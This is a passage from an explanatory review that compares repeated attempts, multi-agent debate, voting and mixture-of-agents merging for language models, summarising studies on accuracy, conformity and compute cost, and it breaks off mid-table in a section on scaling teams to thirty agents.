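| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
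| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks whether a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums must contain a number at least as large as some constant times 2^n. Astra showed that the answer is no.

Adamczewski and Bloom plausibly infer from the extra attempts that spending more finds more solutions. But the budgets, setups and numbers of attempts all varied, so the effect of more attempts can't be separated from the effect of longer ones. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so ten more attempts at the standard limit might have found none of them. Nobody compared many short attempts with a few long ones on the same total budget, which would settle the question.

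On 56 of the other conjectures, Astra made two to five attempts each, 172 in total, and solved none. Three failures on one problem are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, so Astra might well solve a few of these with another try. Together, though, the 172 failures suggest an average success rate of a few percent at most. Astra solved two problems every time and most of the others never, and only three had mixed results.

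Every attempt was a separate run, so these results do not show a team extending the frontier. N agents that share nothing can do only what one agent could do by starting over N times with the same checker, though they finish sooner. A problem with p = 0.001 may look impossible after ten attempts and solvable after three thousand, but p is the same throughout. Problems 74 and 126 needed no repetition, and the other four models failed on both, so the better model accounts for those solutions.

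To go further, attempts would have to build on one another. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, does this by running several agents in parallel that refine proofs using Lean's feedback. In its most elaborate version, an evolutionary algorithm coordinates them. According to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, the full system solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. A simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean later solved all nine as well, at a higher cost on the hardest. It was rerun only on those nine problems, so the result doesn't show how many of them it would have solved starting from all 353.

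By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had not solved at least twelve of those in Epoch AI's runs. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, attributes to one internal model working mostly from a single prompt on about 4,000 problems. A different model therefore probably solved at least some of the conjectures that Astra had not solved in repeated attempts, although the two efforts didn't use matched budgets either.

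## Multi-agent debate

Debating agents read one another's answers before revising their own, so a debate could in principle reach answers that separate attempts would miss. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that many later experiments copy.

Each agent is a copy of the same model, and each first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' full answers into each agent's context and prompts it for an updated answer. All the agents revise at the same time, and the program repeats the step for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues found that the agents almost always ended up agreeing. Later experiments usually take a majority vote over the final answers in case the agents still disagree.

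In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the agents must find the total number of gems. One agent got lost in trial and error and answered 225. Another worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading that solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. A round later, it accepted the correct answer, 595.

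Du and colleagues had three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, debate for two rounds on six tasks. These included arithmetic problems such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, biographies of computer scientists, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For comparison, they had a single agent critique and revise its own answer.

| Task | One answer | One agent revising | Vote | Debate |
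|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Quality of chess moves (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate beat a single answer by 7 to 16 points on the five tasks scored in percent. Its lead over a vote is less certain, since on GSM8K it was four points on 100 questions, about the size of the standard error. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the three factual tasks because the answers were hard to compare, but MMLU answers are letters, which are easy to count.

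They also report debates in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group finished with the right one. Frontier extension could produce this result, but so could luck, since an agent that is wrong once may be right when it tries again.

### Debate against a vote with as many responses

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran the GSM8K experiment with the same model and prompts, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100 and gave the vote as many responses as the debate. Three agents each answered independently and then debated for two rounds, producing nine responses.

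| Responses | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate improved on a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but a vote over three answers already gave almost all of that improvement. The next six responses added half a point when the agents debated and 5.7 points when they worked separately. This comparison still favors debate, because it counts only what the agents write. By the token formula given earlier, with completions making up 80% of a sample's tokens, this debate uses as many tokens as 18.6 samples.

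*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested two models on seven benchmarks and found that a vote over the agents' first answers beat the full debate by about three points on average. Nearly all of that gap comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On the arithmetic one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% alone, 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. On the other five benchmarks, debate was 1.3 points better than voting for Qwen and 1.4 points worse for Llama-3.1-8B, so the two methods were practically tied.

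Averaged over both models, accuracy fell from 71.5% with two rounds of debate to 69.5% with three and 69.1% with five. Accuracy was lower still when a central agent combined the responses at each round, reaching only 43% on arithmetic with Qwen.

The arithmetic results conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting by almost 13 points on that kind of task. The two experiments used different models and numbers of agents, and neither was designed to explain why the results differ. On GSM8K, which has the larger replication, the evidence is more consistent and favours voting.

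### Sensitivity to settings and prompts

Debate involves more design choices than voting, and the results depend heavily on them. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn et al., 2023) compared three debate designs with four alternatives on seven benchmarks, using GPT-3.5, and no method was best on all of them. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the debate procedure of Du and colleagues reached 64% in its best configuration, compared with 60% for both self-consistency and a single agent. Medprompt, which shuffles the answer options and votes without any debate, reached 65% and cost less. On GPQA, a single agent with the best prompt scored 33%, more than any other method.

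Those figures use each method's best configuration, chosen on the same questions used to score it, which favors methods whose scores vary a lot between configurations. Smit and colleagues therefore ran a second test, choosing the settings for each benchmark from results on similar ones. Self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest on the medical questions. On the general questions, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and one debate design, Multi-Persona.

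Multi-Persona assigns one agent to defend an answer and another to disagree with it, while a judge decides. By default, this disagreement made the final answers worse on average than the first agent's opening answer. But when Smit and colleagues adjusted how much the agents were supposed to agree, debate could beat every non-debate method they tried. They conclude that debate may not be worse than the alternatives but is harder to tune. That conclusion is fair, but someone with a new kind of question needs a method that works before it is tuned.

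A good prompt can also provide much of the benefit of discussion. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that one agent with a strong prompt performed almost as well as the best discussion method on a wide range of reasoning tasks. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example. Du and colleagues had tested their agents under this condition.

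In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents and the number of debate rounds separately, each from one to ten with the other held at three. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy rose slightly with more agents and fell slightly with more rounds. Making agents more independent also produced gains of about 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading anything, and up to 7.4% with a design that limits communication. This fits the results of Choi and colleagues, who found that additional answers helped but conversation mostly didn't.

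### Debate against agents that revise alone

In a debate, agents both reconsider the question and read what others wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried to separate the effects of the two. Their teams of ten identical agents answered once and then revised twice before a vote. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, it got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, it read the reasoning of agents working on unrelated problems.

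The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions with larger, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard contains five difficult subjects from MMLU. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% with debate, 65.0% with noise and 66.7% with self-correction. Debate used 17,401 tokens per question, compared with 6,170 for self-correction, and most of the difference was text that the agents had to read.

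Debate did not beat self-correction for any of the three models on either benchmark, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods' scores were too close to separate. The worst case for debate was Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7%, self-correction 48.3% and a single answer 24.7%. Since self-correction tied or won with fewer tokens, matching the token counts exactly would not put debate ahead here. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the usual output budget, and it did as well as the full debate or better with a fraction of the total tokens.

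With Qwen on GSM-Hard, agents scored 63.2% after reading solutions to other problems (the noise condition) and 58.8% after reading solutions to the same problem (debate). The noise result is a little harder to interpret, because the noise was coherent worked reasoning and agents may have picked up useful arithmetic steps or formatting from it.

The results also call for caution because agents saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the part that would have convinced them. All the comparisons except Qwen's on GSM-Hard used only 100 questions. Self-correction isn't dependable either. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 review its own answers twice, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In the 2026 experiment, the ten revising agents also voted, which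 may account for much of their improvement over one answer.

### Correction and corruption

A round of debate changes accuracy through two rates. Let τ₁ be the correction rate, the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during the round, and τ₂ the corruption rate, the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share a of the agents is right before the round, the share afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − τ₂) + (1 − a)τ₁

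The change is τ₁ − a(τ₁ + τ₂), which is positive only if a is below τ₁/(τ₁ + τ₂).

Suppose that in each round an agent corrects a wrong answer with probability τ₁ = 0.3 and abandons a right one with probability τ₂ = 0.1. A round then raises accuracy only if fewer than 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of the agents start out right. If 60% start out right, a round raises that to 66%. If 90% start out right, it lowers that to 84%, because the agents have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. With constant rates, further rounds bring the share closer to 75% from either side. Debate is therefore more likely to help on questions that a model often gets wrong, and a better model needs a much lower τ₂ to benefit.

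Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both rates for every model and benchmark, so the threshold can be worked out for each.

| Model and benchmark | Correction | Corruption | Threshold | Debate accuracy | Self-correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
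| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

In five of the six rows, the team's accuracy after the debate is within about eight points of the threshold, as the formula suggests. This is only a rough check, because the rates describe individual agents and the accuracy comes from a vote of ten. The exception is Qwen on GSM-Hard, where a single answer was right only 25.6% of the time, so two revisions may not have been enough to get near 73%.

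On both benchmarks, Qwen's rates look favourable, but debate did worse than self-correction. An agent can correct a wrong answer just by trying again, so a high correction rate under debate doesn't show that the other agents' arguments caused the corrections.

### Conformity

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among every possible trio drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with it, and less likely with each additional agent that did. Telling the agents that they would score points only for being right didn't reduce the number of right answers they gave up.

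Wynn and colleagues also found that changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. Accuracy was therefore above the threshold at which debate starts to do harm. The counts are weaker evidence that agents are bad at recognising a correct argument. When most agents start out right, there are more right answers to lose, so the losses can outnumber the corrections even if the rate of correction (τ₁) is higher than the rate of loss (τ₂).

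Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often an agent adopted the most common answer from the previous round. For Qwen, the rate was 85.5% on MMLU-Hard and 73.4% on GSM-Hard. The GSM-Hard rate was still 69.4% when each agent read only two peers instead of nine. The measure includes agents that moved to a correct majority for good reasons, so it overstates blind conformity. Still, on MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents agreed more after debate than after self-correction but were right less often. An average of 90.1% backed the winning answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction.

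A team may lose a correct answer that one of its agents already has. With Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the questions, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%. The gaps on MMLU-Hard are less informative, because when ten agents choose among four options, at least one will often be right by luck.

### The expected-belief argument

Choi and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to expect debate to beat voting. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. For each answer it reads from another agent, it adds one to the matching count.

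Suppose the agent reads five answers, its own included, from agents that all have this same belief. On average three of the five are right, so its counts become 6 and 4, and its probability of being right is still 0.6. A lucky round with four right answers would raise it to 0.7, and an unlucky one with two right answers would lower it to 0.5, but these possibilities average out. In general, an agent whose counts add up to S, and whose probability of being right is p, expects np of the n answers it reads to be right. Its new probability is expected to be

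(pS + np)/(S + n) = p

A quantity with this property is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. Debate may move the group towards or away from the right answer, but the average change is zero. In terms of the two rates, every round starts exactly at its own threshold.

In this model, a vote after the debate is slightly less accurate than a vote before it, even if individual agents stay equally accurate. Five agents that are each correct with probability 0.6 produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately. If they first read each other's answers and then answer again, the majority is correct 66.7% of the time, averaged over all possible first-round outcomes. Because the agents have all read the same five answers, their errors are more correlated, so voting improves accuracy less.

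The argument's weak point is that agents in the model only count answers. Real messages also contain reasoning, and if correct reasoning is more convincing than incorrect reasoning, the right answers will count for more and the expected belief will rise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they changed the debate to give correct responses more influence, it did better than the standard version. The model also assumes that all agents start with the same belief. Agents that hold different facts could tell each other something new, and the experiments on that case are discussed later, under hidden-profile tasks.

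The theorem leaves open whether debate can work, but it shows that debate requires agents to recognise correct arguments more often than the number of supporters alone would lead them to. The experiments on small models suggest that agents mostly don't do this.

### Other protocols and mixed models

In fairness to debate, most of this evidence concerns one design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that researchers had settled on a design in which every agent reads every other agent's full text and a final vote decides the answer. They adopted it by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

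*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures of debate to the instructions that agents get. If an agent's goal is to win, it has no reason to be truthful, and in the worst case a judge learns nothing from the debate. If its goal is to reach agreement, it drops disagreements that might have changed the judge's mind. In the collaborative protocol that the paper proposes instead, each of two different models adds evidence that the other missed, admits possible weaknesses in its own claims, and states how confident it is. A program checks that their quotations are exact, and a judge decides. If the two models agree at the start, there is no debate.

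The main test was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task. The measure, F2, combines the share of mistakes a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone 77.3, averaged over ten runs. Together they scored 83.5 with the collaborative protocol, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing. The collaborative protocol also beat a vote over 14 samples from either model, which used about the same number of tokens, and a vote that pooled up to 28 samples from both.

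This is a real advantage at equal compute, but the 2.5-point gain is small and depends on which models are paired. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral-Small, the pair scored 79.4, worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. Part of the gain may come from the quotation check, a small tool that ordinary voting lacks. On GSM8K, the protocol did no better than self-consistency with the same number of calls (90.6% against 90.8% at 16 calls). On a 2024 competition with 30 much harder problems, it solved six and the best single model solved four, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

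Other experiments on mixing models found both gains and losses. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Google's Bard on 20 GSM8K questions. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone 11, and the debate 17, but the experiment did not compare debate with a vote. On MMLU, Wynn and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of a trio of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral from 57.8% to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so using it alone would have been much better. The accuracy of a trio of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On CommonSenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten trios, whether or not they mixed models.

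Another option is to debate only when the agents disagree. Hu and colleagues also ran a two-agent debate under their 960-token limit, although it used much more of that limit than the three-sample vote did. On 300 MuSiQue questions with Llama, debate was right on 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on 37 that the vote got right. When all three samples differed, debate alone was right on 16 questions and the vote alone on only two. When at least two samples agreed, debate alone was right on 31 and the vote alone on 35.

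A system that debated only after a three-way split gained 1.3 points over the better of the two methods for Llama and 1.7 points for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. Such a system also misses many cases where debate would help. In 17 of the 47 questions that debate fixed, all three samples had given the same wrong answer, so there was no split to trigger a debate.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to newer models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied groups of two or three models, including some from the GPT-5.6 family, debating 50 questions about political and social opinions. When told to be friendly, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But in more than 90% of comparisons, a model chose the same option at the end of the debate as at the beginning.

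These questions have no correct answers, so Qian's results can't show whether debate improves accuracy. If newer models are just as stubborn on factual questions, they would conform less than the small ones but also correct fewer of their mistakes, and a vote after the debate would give much the same result as a vote before it. Whether that happens probably depends on the question and the budget. Qian cites a comparison by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which, with budgets held equal, debate or draft merging did best at some budget levels and self-consistency did best at others.

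## Mixture-of-agents: one model merges the drafts of several

Merging has one more model call write a new answer from all the agents' drafts, whereas voting and most debates return an answer that one of the agents wrote. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a project of the company Together AI and three universities, presents the best-known version.

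A mixture-of-agents system works in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, each answer the user's prompt alone. A program puts their answers and the original question into a new prompt, with instructions to combine the answers into one better response rather than just copy them, and a warning that some may be biased or wrong. Each model in the second layer writes its own combined answer from this prompt, and further layers can repeat the step. In the last layer, a single model, the aggregator, combines the previous layer's answers into the one the user sees.

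With n models per layer and l layers, counting the aggregator as the last, this takes n(l − 1) + 1 calls. By the token count used earlier for debate, where r is the completion's share of a sample's tokens, a run costs as much as

k = n(l − 1) + 1 + [n²(l − 2) + n]r

independent samples. The default system had six open-weight models and three layers, which makes 13 calls, or about 47 samples' worth of tokens at r = 0.8. A cheaper two-layer version makes seven calls and costs about 12 samples.

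The main result is from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions typical of what people ask chatbots. The default system scored 65.1% and the two-layer version scored 59.3%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model on the benchmark at the time. The scores are based on a GPT-4 judge's estimates of how likely it is to prefer each response to one from an earlier GPT-4, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the responses are correct.

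The judge also tends to favor long answers, so the benchmark corrects for length. Without the correction, WizardLM-8x22B, one of the six proposers, scored 62.3% alone, higher than the whole system's 59.8%. With it, WizardLM scored 51.3%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the system scored 9.25 and a single GPT-4 Turbo scored 9.31.

### What merging can do that a vote cannot

Suppose a good answer needs five facts, and each draft contains each fact with probability 0.6, independently. A draft has all five about 8% of the time. At least one of six drafts is complete 38% of the time, so a method that picks one draft can't return a complete answer more often than that. But all five facts appear somewhere among the six drafts 98% of the time, so a model that recognised the correct parts could almost always write a complete answer. With twenty facts, a single draft would be complete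 about once in 27,000 tries, but the six drafts together would still contain everything 92% of the time. In principle, then, merging could produce an answer more complete than any of the drafts, which voting can't do. In practice, drafts also contain mistakes, and the aggregator has to tell them apart from the facts.

There is some evidence that aggregators combine drafts rather than just choosing one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared merging drafts with having the same aggregator pick the most consistent one, using seven calls for each method on AlpacaEval 2.0. Merging scored 59.1% and picking 53.8% with drafts from six different models, and 65.7% and 60.2% with six drafts from WizardLM. Wang and colleagues also found that merging clearly beat asking the aggregator to choose the best draft.

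Individual answers show the same pattern. For the question "How do you become an author?", the judge gave the six drafts preference scores between 0 and 0.16 and gave the merged answer 0.33. For a question about the song "Smooth", the merged answer took the fact that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the charts from one draft and the collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana from another. The merged answer and the best draft both scored 0.99. Across the benchmark, merged answers shared more wording with the drafts that the judge preferred, which would also happen if the aggregator mostly rewrote the best draft.

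These results depend on a judge that may favor answers that cover more points, so mathematics is a stricter test. On MATH, Llama-3-70B scored 45.6% alone and 58.4% after reading the six drafts, and Mixtral-8x22B went from 28.2% to 53.4%. Much of the gain probably comes from weaker models adopting the answers of stronger ones. The best merged result in any layer was 4 points higher than the 54.4% scored by WizardLM, the best single model. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for a vote over the same drafts, which might have gained as much.

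When the drafts already agree, merging seems to add nothing. In *MOSAIC* (2026), three models chosen to suit each question answered 2,100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All three agreed on 960 of them, and their shared answer was right 82.9% of the time. An aggregator scored 82.4% on the same 960 questions. Any gain has to come from the questions on which the drafts differ, so a system could skip the aggregator on almost half of these questions.

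### Drafts from several models or from one

Wang and colleagues argued for using different models. With six drafts and two layers, a mix of models scored 61.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.7% for six drafts from one model. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they kept the same aggregator but took all six drafts from WizardLM, the strongest proposer. This variant, which they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mix. A three-layer mix scored about the same as Self-MoA, 65.4%, but used 13 calls instead of seven.

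The two results conflict less than they seem to. The single model behind the 56.7% was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, because the same figure appears for that model in a separate comparison of proposers. In that comparison, WizardLM as the only proposer reached 63.8%, which is better than the mix. So which model writes the drafts matters more than whether several models write them.

Li and colleagues then tried three small models with different specialties on MMLU, MATH, and CRUX, a test of predicting the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. They tested 13 mixtures of six drafts each, with the generalist model as the aggregator.

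| Benchmark | Best model for the task, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Drafts from the best model, generalist merges | Drafts from the best model, same model merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 69.8% |

Merging drafts from one model beat every mixture, although the margin on MMLU was tiny. On CRUX and MATH, the best mixture also did worse than a single answer from the right specialist (first column). Merging its own drafts improved the specialist's score by only about 3 points on MMLU and CRUX and 0.2 on MATH, and took several times the compute. The table has no voting results for comparison.

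To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues measured the quality of a set of drafts as the average accuracy of the models that wrote them. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different drafts the set contains. Six identical drafts score 1 and six completely dissimilar ones score 6. They varied the models and the sampling temperature to get about 70 sets of drafts per benchmark, and fitted

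t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the merged accuracy, q the quality and d the variety, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Both helped, but quality helped more. The weight on quality (α) was 2.6 on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH, and the weight on variety (β) was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. The fit explained roughly 70 to 77% of the variation.

Adding a weaker model usually increases variety but lowers average quality. The ratio α/β is the number of standard deviations of variety a mixture must gain to offset the loss of one standard deviation of quality. It is 3.2 on CRUX and 1.4 on MMLU. These ratios come from correlations across sets built from three models, so the exact values may not carry over to other models.

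Mixing should therefore pay when the models are about equally good, but the evidence for this is thin. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. Three drafts from each gave 70.7%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and six from Llama gave 71.3%, so the mix landed between the two. On a blend of all three benchmarks, where the system isn't told which task a question belongs to, two of the 13 mixtures beat six drafts from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. The clearest gain came after a model had already merged 30 of its own drafts. Adding the equally good Llama then raised accuracy by about 2 points, and adding a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. (Different model families may also make less correlated errors, which matters more in larger teams.)

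As the number of drafts from the same model grew from 6 to 30, accuracy on MMLU and CRUX sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The drafts start to repeat one another, and the aggregator has a harder time using so many.

### Merging against voting at equal compute

Neither of those experiments gave a plain vote the same compute as merging. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) did, and it reports the main equal-compute result in favor of teams. The study tested 34 configurations of four methods: self-consistency, debate, mixture-of-agents, and one agent that critiques and revises its own answer. The main test used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, with a check on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

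The model was Llama 3.1 70B compressed to 4-bit precision, and it has no separate reasoning mode. It wrote all the drafts and merged them, so this was the single-model variant.

They measured compute as estimated running time, which is the time to read the input plus the time to write the output. Each part takes as long as the slower of two operations, doing the arithmetic or loading the model's weights from memory. The arithmetic is slower when reading, but loading is slower when writing because the hardware has to load the weights again for every new token. They assumed eight Nvidia A100 chips answering 16 requests at once, which makes the estimated time to write a token about 12.5 times the time to read one.

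That favors merging, which involves a lot of input text. The table converts each method's usage into an equivalent number of samples, first with these formulas and then by plain token count, using the earlier example of a 100-token prompt and 400-token answers.

| Method on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | Cost by running time | Cost by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Vote over 10 samples | 68.7% | 10 | 10 |
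| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 9 | 21 |
| Merging, 3 models, 2 layers | 70.1% | 4 | 6 |
| Merging, 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% | 20 | 60 |

The best vote scored 68.7%. Debate beat it by 1.3 points and merging by 2.7. For the largest merging system, the claim of equal compute depends on how much less compute reading a token takes than writing one. With 64 requests at once instead of 16, writing would take only about three times as much compute as reading, and that system would use as much compute as 32 samples instead of 20. It also used far more tokens than any vote tested.

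The smaller system, with three proposers and one aggregator, is better evidence. It beat the ten-sample vote by 1.4 points and used fewer resources by either measure. But that gap is only 14 questions out of 1,000, and Wunderlich and colleagues put the uncertainty on each score at about 3 points. They also tried many more settings for merging than for voting and scored them on the same questions, which makes the best merging result look a little better than it is. Merging also came out ahead on BBH and with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, though, so the gain is unlikely to be all luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers the comparison undetermined, and his own test with an 8-billion-parameter model put merging 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens.

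Voting levelled off at about ten samples, while merging kept improving up to the largest system tested. This is probably because a vote can do no better than the model's most common answer, whereas each merging layer reads the old answers and writes new ones, and so can change which one is most common. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that merging also kept improving for longer than debate because a merging model reads only the layer before it. A debater's context includes its earlier exchanges, so it grows with every round.

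Extra compute helped most on hard questions. Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 times and called a question hard if fewer than a quarter of its answers were right. Averaged over all the methods, using 15 to 20 times the compute of one answer raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. The gain on hard questions is still mostly in reliability, since one agent already got 8.4% of them right. Some of it may also be chance, if that 8.4% comes from the same 20 answers used to classify the questions.

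Merging was usually most efficient with one more model than layers: three models and two layers, four and three, or five and four. On BBH and with the smaller Llama, two of those three settings were again among the best for the compute they used. Below about three times the compute of one answer, merging isn't possible and voting is the better choice. About five times the compute of one answer gives most of the gain from merging.

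Good drafts mattered much more than a good aggregator, in line with the trade-off that Li and colleagues found. With five models and four layers, 70B proposers and an 8B aggregator scored 69.6%, while 8B proposers and a 70B aggregator scored 52.9%, more than 11 points below a single answer from the 70B model. Three 70B proposers and two 8B ones scored 67.5%, less than three 70B proposers alone in a smaller system. No method got the 8B model above 53% on MMLU-Pro at any budget tested, although the largest setups used more compute than a single answer from the 70B model.

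## Growing a team from one agent to thirty

Most of the debating and merging teams described so far had two to ten agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, grew teams from one agent to thirty and measured how much evidence the extra agents added. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, showed that people pulled less hard on average as their group grew.

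The measure comes from survey research. Thirty people from three households give a pollster less information than thirty strangers, because members of a household tend to agree. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' results. It is 0 if knowing that one agent is right doesn't help to predict whether another is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the team's average result is then 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be with N independent agents. So the team carries as much evidence as

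N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents, which is its effective team size. At ρ = 0.5, thirty agents count as 30/15.5, or about 1.9. Ten agents already count as 1.8, and no team can exceed 1/ρ, which is two. Even at ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten.

### Whether correlation falls as the team grows

That limit assumes ρ stays the same in larger teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow it to fall, using ρ = cN^(−β), where c sets the overall level of correlation and β sets how fast it drops as agents join. The table shows what this implies when c is 0.5.

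| β | Effective team size, 30 agents | Effective team size, 300 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |

If β = 0, the team's effective size levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but only in proportion to N^β. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the number of agents.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a hard ceiling in debates. In the paper's model, each majority answer that a dissenting agent reads has some chance of converting it, so disagreement shrinks by a constant factor per message. Reading two peers for six rounds should therefore have about the same effect as reading four peers for three. Bertalanič and Fortuna tried both and got similar agreement, although the rule was less accurate for single-round debates. If neither the chance of conversion nor the agreement before the debate depends on team size, the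 final agreement doesn't either, and β is 0. To avoid the ceiling, the chance of conversion and the initial agreement would both have to shrink towards zero as the team grows.

### What the thirty agents produced

The main experiment tested teams of up to thirty identical agents on MMLU-Hard, GSM-Hard and GPQA Diamond, using the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. The procedure was much the same as in the researchers' ten-agent experiment, again with debate, self-correction and noise (reasoning about unrelated problems) as the three conditions. Smaller tests added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, a thinking model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and teams that mixed the three main models. The researchers fitted the formula to 44 combinations of model, benchmark and condition in all.

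The fits mostly use a count of effective answers, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the team's final answers in bits. The count is one if all thirty agents agree, two if they split evenly between two answers, and thirty if every answer is different. The table gives this count for thirty Qwen2.5-7B agents, along with the effective team size implied by the correlation between agents' correctness.

| Benchmark and method | Effective answers | Effective team size | Accuracy |
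|---|---|---|---|
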